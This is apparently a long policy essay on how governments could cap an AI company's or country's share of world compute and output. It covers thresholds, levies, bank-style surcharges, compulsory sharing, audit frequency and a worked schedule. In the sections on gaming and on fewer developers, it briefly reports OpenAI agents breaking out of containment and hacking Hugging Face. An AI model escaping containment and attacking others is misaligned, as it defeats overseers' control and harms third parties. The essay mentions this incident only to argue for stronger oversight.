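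Trade weakens the argument. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output first. Davidson thinks AI could raise a country's share that far, and cites Britain, whose share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, and the United States would have 72%. The same rise would give China about two-thirds. One precedent that took four centuries is weak support for a forecast. But a group of countries could pass the halfway mark sooner, since the United States and its main allies already produce slightly more than half.

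No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on machines and materials from many countries, so a leading country that stopped trading would suffer badly at first. Davidson replies that the others would suffer too. If every country's output fell by two-thirds, their shares of world output would stay the same, and a leader whose economy doubled every year would soon recover. The leader could also separate its economy gradually, or use the threat of leaving to get better terms.

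His other argument is about unclaimed resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that took control of the solar system would have far more than everyone else. But it is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could seize more than 90% of those resources or only about 60%. If it could seize only about 60%, space would not make it dominant, but could still make existing dominance permanent. Otherwise, a leader could lose its advantage when technology reached its limits and other countries caught up.

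Davidson extends the analysis to a single company with $1 trillion of physical capital and a nine-month lead in AI. To exceed the world's roughly $400 trillion before others caught up, its capital would have to double every month. Davidson expects a doubling time of about a year when AI first reaches human level, so he thinks the company probably wouldn't succeed. He has since decided that success is more plausible with later, more capable AI.

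### Whether others can copy fast enough

The strongest objection to the growth argument is that the technology would spread to other countries. China's DeepSeek built on American training methods, and other countries can train models on the answers an AI company sells. Davidson also points out that most of the world's factories, materials and workers are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to, say, German manufacturers, and the robots those manufacturers made would be in Germany and could build more robots there.

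But ordinary diffusion may be too slow. A technology that took a year to copy could be obsolete by the time rivals had it, and they might not understand how it worked. Suppose the rest of the world follows the same path as the leader, one year behind. If output doubles every year, the leader produces two-thirds of the world's output. If it doubles every three or four months, the leader produces about 90%.

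Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large and coordinated effort to stop diffusion. Its government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies, making the country poorer in the short run to increase its share. Competing businesses and voters who value free trade would resist. He thinks such an effort is most likely if the United States and its allies extend their controls on chip exports to hold back authoritarian countries, or if a small group seizes power in a leading country and uses AI to control its economy. He is unsure how strong diffusion will be.

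If the leader would have to try this hard, a country that adopts a limit and grows slightly more slowly than its rivals doesn't automatically become irrelevant, though it might if it is excluded from the leader's technology.

### Do other states combine against a leader?

In theory, the more powerful a leading state becomes, the more other states resist it by forming alliances or refusing to trade. This *balancing* resembles the rising resistance k·s, but it isn't an automatic limit, because no rule determines when it starts. Each government has to decide each time whether to resist, and usually hopes that others will take on the burden.

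History gives little reason to rely on other states to balance a rising power. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (William Wohlforth, Richard Little and colleagues, 2007) studied eight cases spanning more than 2,000 years and found no general tendency towards balance. In ancient China, for instance, the state of Qin conquered its rivals one after another, taking the last in 221 BC.

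Modern Europe was better at resisting dominant states, and formed coalitions against Louis XIV and Napoleon. But Jack Levy and William Thompson (2010) found in *Balancing on Land and at Sea* that states combined much less often against the leading sea power than against a dominant land power. When power at sea became more concentrated, opposing coalitions became fewer and smaller, and states allied with the leader more often than against it. Levy and Thompson's explanation is that sea powers wanted access to markets more than they wanted their neighbours' territory.

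A country that grew through AI and trade would look more like those sea powers than like Napoleon. Without an invasion, other countries would have no clear signal to act, and each would lose by acting alone. If trade with the leader adds 5% to a small country's income, refusing to trade costs it that 5% and barely slows the leader. The data cover military alliances, so they may miss economic responses such as tariffs and export controls, but those also require countries to act together.

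A coalition would also have to form early. In Davidson's analysis, the other countries can together outgrow the leader only while it has less than half of world output. A country that starts with a quarter reaches half in about 22 years if its growth advantage is 5% a year, but in less than three years if the advantage is 50%. Coalition members might distrust one another. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold such a group together, and that a government could prevent a split within one country.

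Nuclear weapons protect a country's independence better than its share of world output does. The United States has a much larger economy than North Korea but can't simply dictate to it. As long as a smaller state could retaliate after an attack, outproducing it would not be enough to control it. A leading country with far better technology might eventually find a way to stop that retaliation.

### The argument from the race abroad

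Opponents of a national limit can argue that it only changes which country's actor becomes dominant. Suppose two countries start with equal output. One taxes its largest owners, which slows its growth to 30% a year, while the other grows by 40%. After ten years, the first country's share of their combined output has fallen from half to about a third. If the first country is a democracy and the second a dictatorship, people in both may end up worse off than if the democracy had let its own companies grow. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause.

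This is a serious argument against limits that slow a whole economy, but many limits don't. A ceiling on one company's share of compute leaves other domestic companies free to build the data centres that it can't. A levy payable in shares changes who owns the capital and needn't reduce the amount of capital, if the new owners keep it invested. Term limits and expiry dates on special voting shares slow growth even less. These limits can still slow growth somewhat, because large companies may be more efficient and owners may invest less if they expect to lose their shares.

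A leading country can also slow down for a while without losing its lead. If it starts with three times its rival's output and grows by 30% a year instead of 40%, while the rival grows by 40%, it stays ahead for almost 15 years. A country that is level with its rival would fall behind immediately, and one that is already behind would fall further back. The argument that a country can't slow down because of its rivals is therefore weakest in the leading country, although that country's companies have the most to gain from making it.

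The argument also assumes that winning the race protects the winner's citizens. A government or company that outgrew the rest of the world without domestic limits would have as much power over those citizens as over foreigners. Powerful actors can also use a foreign threat, real or not, as an excuse to remove checks they dislike.

Countries could also make part of a limit conditional on what others do. A law might set a levy of 5% on the largest holdings of compute and raise it to 30% once countries with most of the world's compute had adopted the same rule. Each country could then commit before the others did, without imposing the higher levy alone. The countries would have to inspect one another's data centres. Trammell and Patel hope that AI might make it possible to monitor compliance and punish cheating more reliably.

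### What one country can limit by itself

A country acting alone does best to limit something that an actor cannot take away with it.

| What the country limits | Why moving doesn't avoid it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to its residents | The customers stay | AI that a company uses for itself |
| Land | It can't move | Most capital, since land and other natural resources earn only about 5% of income |
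| Power supply | A local data centre needs electricity | Data centres abroad or with their own generators |
| Access to its market | The company must accept the conditions to sell there | Companies that no longer need the market |

Limits on electricity supply are the easiest of these to apply before a company becomes dominant. A regulator could refuse a new grid connection to any company that already used more than a fixed share of the country's data-centre electricity. Inspectors can measure electricity use more easily than profits or software. But the rule would only stop the company from growing in that country, and the company might build its next data centre abroad.

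Conditions on market access can reach further, because a country can base them on a company's worldwide size. It could require any company with more than 20% of the world's compute to license its models to competitors before selling to local customers. The European Union already uses its large market this way when it sets fines under the Digital Markets Act as a share of worldwide turnover. A country that produces something essential to chipmaking could attach similar conditions to its exports.

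How much a country can demand from a company depends on what the company would lose by leaving. If a company earns $20 billion a year in a market, it would probably accept conditions that cost it $15 billion a year but not $25 billion. The country's influence shrinks if the company grows mainly elsewhere. A market that provides 20% of the company's profits today would provide only 4% after five years if profits there grew by 5% a year and profits elsewhere grew by 50%. Small countries can slow their loss of influence by setting conditions together, as the members of the European Union do, and they have most to gain from doing so while the company still needs their customers.

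## Designing resistance that rises with dominance

A government that still has leverage over a leading AI company, alone or with other governments, must decide what kind of limit to impose. Resistance that rises with the company's share is the most promising kind, because it caps that share instead of only delaying its growth. Whoever drafts such a rule must choose what to measure, how steeply the resistance rises, what the company gives up and how often officials check.

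### Fixed thresholds and shares

Most AI laws set their thresholds at a fixed amount of training compute. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models whose training takes more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). Its heaviest duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk.

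Some leading models already fall below California's threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN called this bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large data centres, since smaller ones might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models probably took more than 10²⁶ operations. Nesov calculates that if Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶, better methods would now let a developer match it with about 10²⁶.

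Over time, a fixed compute threshold can miss dangerous models while catching companies that are nowhere near dominant. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls roughly threefold a year. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations when California passed its law in 2025 would need about a third as many in 2026 and a ninth in 2027. Meanwhile, the largest training runs have grown about 4.5-fold a year. At that rate, a run as large as today's largest would be about 1% the size of the largest in three years.

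Legislators could let an agency update the number. SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have allowed this and raised its dollar amounts with inflation, according to ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. Inflation is the wrong index because, at 3% a year, it would raise $100 million to only $109 million after three years. SB 53 is less flexible. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a large developer, along with a requirement for independent audits from 2030, to win over opponents. The California Department of Technology has asked the public how the law should define its terms, but it can only recommend changes.

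A limit set as a share needs no such updating. A rule for companies with more than 5% of the world's compute can never apply to more than 19 of them, however fast computing grows. A limit based on ranking has a similar advantage. In December 2026, California's attorney general and a state senator introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would apply to the five fastest-moving AI laboratories, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). It would cap the share of its computing power that each laboratory can devote to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI designs its own successors.

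That cap is set as a share of each laboratory's own compute, though, so it would slow the leaders without making them more equal. If the cap were 20%, a laboratory with ten times its rival's compute could still do ten times as much of this research. To limit dominance, legislators would have to base the cap on each laboratory's share of the world's compute.

Shares depend on an estimate of the total, and if that estimate is a fifth too low, a company with 16% of the world's compute appears to have 20%. Shares are also a poor guide to physical danger, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is as dangerous when fifty companies have it as when one does. Safety rules therefore need a measure of what a model can do, even though limits on power need a measure of relative size. Most AI laws were written for safety, and *The Digital Gorilla* observes that European rules in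 particular focus on how people use AI and give comparatively little attention to concentrated power upstream.

Limits could also be based on measures other than compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more chips. But it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage, so a company could improve a model a great deal without changing its pretraining loss. Kaplan supports shared measures but lists three drawbacks that a full system would have to offset.

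Using several measures makes evasion harder. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists a capability test and six numerical thresholds: market value, capital raised, research spending, revenue, training compute and staff. A commission could adjust the compute threshold, but the other five are fixed. The staff threshold is 500 employees, which a company run mainly by AI might never reach.

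### The Windfall Clause

Two existing designs show what a rising schedule can do. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the *Windfall Clause*, a contract in which an AI company would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous relative to world output. The table shows their illustrative brackets and what a company would owe if world output were $100 trillion.

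| Profits as a share of world output | Rate on profits in this bracket | Example of the total payment |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Nothing on $100 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $9 billion on $1 trillion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1.8 trillion on $10 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $6.8 trillion on $20 trillion |

The brackets are set as shares of the economy, so they scale with it as it grows. A promise to pay also has a low expected cost while such profits seem unlikely, so a company has less reason to refuse.

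However, the clause is a weak limit on power. Suppose a company grows by 50% a year by reinvesting all its profits. It would still grow by 41% when its profits reached a tenth of world output, and by 33% when they reached a fifth. Its growth would never fall below 25%, because the average share of profits owed under the clause never reaches 50%. A company could also keep its reported profits low by spending everything on research and new data centres. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted to spread the benefits of AI, and payments this large would be very useful for that. They did not design the brackets to stop a company from growing.

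Nobody has tested the clause at the scale it was meant for. OpenAI's profit cap was the closest equivalent at a leading AI company, and OpenAI removed it long before the cap would have required any payment.

### Surcharges for important banks

Bank regulators have more experience. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, decided that banks whose failure would do the most damage should fund themselves with more of their shareholders' money, or *capital*. Regulators score each bank on its size, its links to other banks, how hard it would be to replace, its complexity and its cross-border activity. The score is roughly the bank's average share of all large banks' activity, in hundredths of a percentage point, so a score of 130 means a share of about 1.3%.

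| Score | Extra capital, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|
| 130 to 229 | 1% |
| 230 to 329 | 1.5% |
| 330 to 429 | 2% |
| 430 to 529 | 2.5% |
| 530 to 629 | 3.5% |

The highest bracket is meant to stay empty and discourage the largest banks from growing into it. If a bank does enter it, the regulators add another bracket above.

The extra capital stays in the bank, but it slows growth. Suppose a bank retains profits worth 1% of its risk-weighted assets each year. Those profits can support growth of 10% a year if the bank needs capital equal to 10% of those assets, but only 7.4% if it needs 13.5%. The resistance is therefore at most about 2.6 percentage points of annual growth, and a bank that can sell new shares may avoid much of it.

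The evidence suggests a modest effect. Aurélien Violon, Dominique Durant and Oana Toader found that banks on the list expanded their balance sheets more slowly than other banks after regulators began identifying them. A slowdown of that size is useful in an industry where large banks rarely outgrow one another by more than a few points, but it would hardly affect an AI company growing 50 points faster than its rivals.

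Banks also learned to manage their scores. Markus Behn and colleagues at the European Central Bank found that at the end of the year, when regulators measured the activities that count towards the score, banks cut back some of them. In 2023 the US Federal Reserve proposed to average the measurements over the year instead, and to narrow the brackets so that a small change in the score would no longer move a bank's surcharge by half a percentage point.

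The Federal Reserve made another mistake that AI legislators should avoid. The stricter of its two methods compared banks with fixed totals from 2012 and 2013, so a bank's score could rise because the economy had grown, even if the bank's share of banking had not changed.

### Money, shares or compute

A schedule must also specify what the company gives up. Money is easiest to collect, but a company that expects to dominate the economy can usually raise more from investors. Taking equity changes who benefits from the company and possibly who controls it, but doesn't change its share of the world's compute. Neither slows the company much unless the payments are very large.

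Compute is a more direct choice, and limiting a company's share of it is less drastic than it sounds if the total is growing fast. Suppose everyone else's compute doubles in a year while a leading company, with its 50-point advantage, would otherwise increase its own 3.3-fold. If a limit holds the company's share constant, its compute can only double too. It can then buy less than half as many new chips as it wanted, but it keeps all the chips it already owns. A ceiling requires confiscation or forced sales only when the total stops growing.

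Someone also has to receive the money or compute. If the government kept the proceeds of a 40% levy on a company with a fifth of the world's compute, it would gain 8% of the world's compute in a year and might soon become the dominant actor itself.

### Taking away secrecy

In *Balance of Power*, Vitalik Buterin argues that governments should reduce companies' secrecy by requiring them to spread their technology more widely. Some rules already do this. The European Union made phone manufacturers adopt a common charging port, and bans on non-compete agreements let employees take what they know to a rival. *Copyleft* licences let anyone use a program on condition that they share their own improvements under the same terms.

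He also suggests a charge that rises with how proprietary a product is, somewhat like the EU's carbon border charge, which makes importers pay for emissions that occurred abroad. A company that kept its technology entirely to itself would pay the most, and one that shared it with the public would pay nothing. He also proposes *adversarial interoperability*, in which outsiders build products that connect to a dominant company's service without needing its permission.

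Suppose the charge is 20% of revenue for a company that keeps its models secret, 10% for one that licenses them to rivals on equal terms, and nothing for one that publishes them. A company with annual revenue of $100 billion would pay $20 billion a year to keep its models secret. An ordinary company might decide that secrecy isn't worth that much, but a company whose secrets could win it a large share of the world economy would gladly pay. The charge therefore has to rise with the company's share as well as with its secrecy.

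Legislators could also shorten the time that the largest companies can keep their methods secret. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that effective training compute, which combines more chips with better algorithms, increases more than tenfold a year. At a tenfold rate, rivals who receive the leader's methods after a year have the equivalent of a tenth of its current effective compute, and those who receive them after three months have a little over half. A company with 10% of the world's compute might be allowed to keep its methods secret for a year, and one with 25% for only three months.

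A levy on money or compute has to offset the leader's growth advantage every year, whereas sharing the leader's secrets can reduce the advantage itself. The combined total may even grow faster, because the others catch up.

But published models may not spread much power. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that the best private models may stay ahead of the open ones, and that using or profiting from open models may still take a lot of capital. Compulsory sharing solves the first problem if the delay before publication is short. It doesn't solve the second, so it must be combined with a limit on compute or a wider distribution of capital.

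Vincent and colleagues would rather create more centres of market power. Journalists, researchers and others who produce the information AI companies train on would form groups to bargain over its use. A large enough group could demand payment or restrict what a company does with a model. This could slow a company that still needs new human writing and research. The groups would lose leverage under full automation if AI systems produced better information themselves.

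### Does a wealth tax leave governments unchecked?

Buterin thinks Thomas Piketty's proposed global wealth tax might restrain billionaires but would leave authoritarian governments and other powerful bodies unchecked, and might even make people more vulnerable to them. His own approach, compulsory sharing, could apply to any actor that depends on exclusive technology. Countries and companies that share would trade freely with one another, while those that refuse would have to develop alone.

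He is right that a tax office does not tax its own government. A levy that enriches the treasury gives the state more power, which is particularly dangerous if the state has its own AI systems. But a government could exempt itself from a sharing rule just as easily, by declaring its models military secrets. Other countries might then refuse it access to their technology. That would hurt a small country, but in Forethought's analysis a country with more than half of world output could outgrow the rest without trade.

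Compulsory sharing therefore extends further than a wealth tax, but it still needs an enforcer independent of the actor it restrains. Within a country, the law could at least apply the same schedule to the government's compute as to a company's and give courts the power to enforce it.

### How often to measure, and who checks

A schedule can respond to a company's growing dominance only as quickly as officials can measure it. SB 53 normally requires large developers to send the state a risk assessment every three months and all frontier developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, according to the National Law Review. The Keeping Human Control of AI Act would require monthly reports that an independent body verifies, and officials would adjust the caps each quarter. These intervals suit fast-growing companies much better than an annual tax return does.

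Ordinary procedure can use up a short interval. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of an advisory meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine, which took place almost a month after the trial results. The delay may have been because US regulators must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead, which is about a sixth of a quarter.

Self-reported figures also need an auditor who can see the evidence and publish it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard this is when access is voluntary. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, received unusually deep access and was free to state its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the details could help other AI developers. That reason is plausible, and METR could disclose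 that evidence had been redacted. But a public schedule can't depend on figures that only the company and one assessor have seen.

An official auditor could see the confidential details while the public saw only the totals. Chip manufacturers, cloud providers and electricity suppliers could each report what they had sold, so a company would have to deceive several of them to hide much compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company allocates compute and describes its plan to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. If every large developer had to do the same, and the state chose and paid the evaluators, much of the necessary information would exist.

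*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the US think tank AEI, argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a fair objection to rules about how to build a model, but a schedule based on shares needs less revision. It still needs the information that transparency provides, so the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois are a sensible first step towards one. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the risk of stopping at transparency. Acting too early can entrench bad policy, but waiting for better evidence can leave society exposed.

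The law must also specify whether the limit applies during a dispute. If a company can suspend the limit while it argues over the figures, one with a 50-point growth advantage could go from 20% of the world's compute to about 35% during an 18-month case. The limit should apply as soon as officials publish the measurement, and the state can compensate the company with interest if it later wins. A wrongful charge is usually easier to reverse than a lead that has grown too large to challenge, but judges would need to be able to stop an obviously wrongful charge within days.

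### A worked schedule

A schedule that adds 2.5 percentage points of resistance for each point of share would limit a company growing 50 points faster than everyone else to 20% of the world's compute. But it would be needlessly harsh on slower companies, since one growing five points faster than everyone else would be limited to 2%.

A better schedule applies no resistance to the first 10% of share, then adds five points of resistance for each further point of share. The table compares where the two schedules stop a company's growth.

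| Growth advantage | 5 points | 20 points | 50 points | 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points of resistance for each point of share | 2% | 8% | 20% | 40% |
| None up to 10%, then 5 points for each point | 11% | 14% | 20% | 30% |

The second schedule keeps the ceiling in a narrower range when nobody knows how fast companies will grow. An even steeper schedule would narrow the range further, but it would also make delay more dangerous.

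Suppose officials measure the company's share at the start of each period, spend that period auditing the figure, and apply the resulting resistance throughout the next one. The company therefore faces no resistance in the first period. It has a constant 50-point advantage, and its share when the law takes effect is 2%, 10% or 25%.

| Share when the law takes effect | Resistance at that share | Highest share with yearly measurement | Highest share with quarterly measurement |
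|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 26%, after seven years | 20% |
| 10% | None | 27%, after three years | 20% |
| 25% | 75 points | 35%, after one year | 27%, after three months |

With yearly measurement, the company that starts at 10% exceeds the ceiling because the resistance it faces is based on an earlier, smaller share. In the third year, it faces only 27 points of resistance, based on the 15% it had a year after the law took effect, although it already has 23%. The company that starts at 25% falls to 11% after four years because officials keep basing its resistance on an earlier, larger share. Its share then rises again and swings around 20% for years.

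Quarterly measurement removes most of this. The two smaller companies rise toward 20% without passing it. The largest peaks at 27% and is back to about 21% after two years. A provisional charge on the first day would reduce that overshoot.

The schedule can still fail if the growth advantage is larger than expected. With a 100-point advantage, the company settles at a 30% share. Legislators could guard against this by adding ten points of resistance to the schedule for every quarter in which the company's measured share is above 20%, and removing ten for every quarter in which it is below. A company that started at 10% with a 100-point advantage would then peak at about 26% and be back under 20% after a little over three years. Its share would dip to 16% before recovering, so the company would face less predictable rules, but nobody would need to forecast its growth correctly.

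### Splitting, gaming and capture

A rising schedule rewards companies for looking smaller. A company with 20% of the world's compute faces 50 points of resistance under the rule above, but four companies with 5% each face none. The owners of a dominant company might therefore split it into allied firms that share models and lend one another chips. Signs of this include common investors or directors, identical software, and capacity that moves between firms just before a measurement. The law should add together everything the same people can direct, including rented compute.

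A gap between the official measure and other signs of power suggests that companies are gaming the measure. If a company's share of compute is flat but its models do a growing share of the world's work, regulators are probably measuring the wrong thing. Averaging the measure over the whole quarter and checking it unannounced would prevent the year-end tricks that banks used.

Thresholds can also miss events that people would expect them to catch. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California did not consider the incident serious enough to meet SB 53's reporting threshold. An automatic rule needs to let officials respond to such cases without giving them so much discretion that the rule stops mattering.

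California's latest proposals lean towards discretion. In November 2026, a panel of experts recommended giving the state the power to order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system itself, which is a reasonable condition for an emergency (Johnson, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026).

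A power to change limits on growth every quarter is easier to abuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports the Keeping Human Control of AI Act and notes that it lets the government decide where the limits move. A governor could tighten them for a critic and loosen them for a donor. To make the limits automatic, the legislature would have to write the formula into the law and let officials do only the measuring.

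A state that wants to take over a company rather than limit it also reveals this by keeping the compute it collects, demanding board seats, or exempting its own projects from the schedule. Distributing the proceeds among many independent owners removes most of the temptation to take over.

Lost investment is harder to detect, because the rule is meant to slow the leader. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and would bring in $12 billion. If the rule takes a fifth of the income, the company keeps only $9.6 billion and won't build it. A rival below the threshold might build it instead, in which case society loses little. The warning sign is that investment slows across the industry, not only at the leading company.

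Compulsory sharing carries a greater risk of this kind. Vincent and colleagues explain that because information is so cheap to copy, competition drives its price towards zero, which leaves little reason to produce it. A developer that must publish a model after three months has only those three months to earn back the model's cost. A ceiling on compute does not require the developer to reveal its secrets, and a sharing rule that applies only to the largest companies still lets smaller ones profit from a discovery.

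### The case for fewer developers

Spreading power among more companies can also increase the risk of catastrophe. Suppose each company that can build a dangerous model has a 2% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, through an accident or by letting the wrong person use it. With four such companies, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 8%. With forty, it is about 55%. Inspectors can also watch four companies much more closely than forty, and four can more easily agree to slow down.

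Competition may also raise the risk for each company. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that can win a race to build AI by spending less on safety. They found that the danger increases when the teams know more about one another's capabilities. Rules that make the leader share its methods would increase that knowledge and narrow the leader's advantage.

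Falling costs make the argument more urgent. *California SB 53 September 2025* (ETO AGORA, 2025) states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose a significant catastrophic risk in future. Nobody can recall a published model that turns out to be dangerous.

One reply is that the 2% depends on the kind of developer. A company that dominates the world has no rival able to expose its mistakes or resist its systems if they go wrong. If four companies each run a quarter of the world's AI and one loses control of its systems, the other three may be able to help contain the damage, whereas a single dominant company's failure could affect everything. A dominant company might also decide for itself how much risk everyone else should bear, because an overseer would struggle to refuse it anything.

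Recent experience doesn't show that having only a few leading developers is enough for safety either. OpenAI is one of the largest, and its agents hacked Hugging Face. That incident is only weak evidence about what forty developers would do, since smaller companies might have had worse incidents with the same models, or failed to notice them.

Buterin proposes developing defences, such as more secure software and better protection against pandemics, alongside the technology, so that a world with many powerful actors is safer. Defenders would need access to capable models to do this. There is no general reason to expect the defences to arrive in time. Developers can fix a software vulnerability within days of its discovery, but ventilation systems and vaccine factories take longer to build.

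The objection is much stronger against publishing models than against dividing ownership. A ceiling of 20% still allows an industry of five large developers, and inspectors could visit all of them. Distributing a company's shares among millions of people creates no new developers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. People can have access to a model without receiving its weights.

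A government that worries about both dangers could therefore begin by spreading the shares of the largest companies among more owners, then limit each company's compute. If it also needed to spread capability, it could require the leading company to license its models to a few rivals that meet the same security standards. Publication would come last, and only for models that independent testers had found safe to release. Five inspected developers might still form a cartel or defer to the same government, so the licences should go to companies with different owners, in more than one country.
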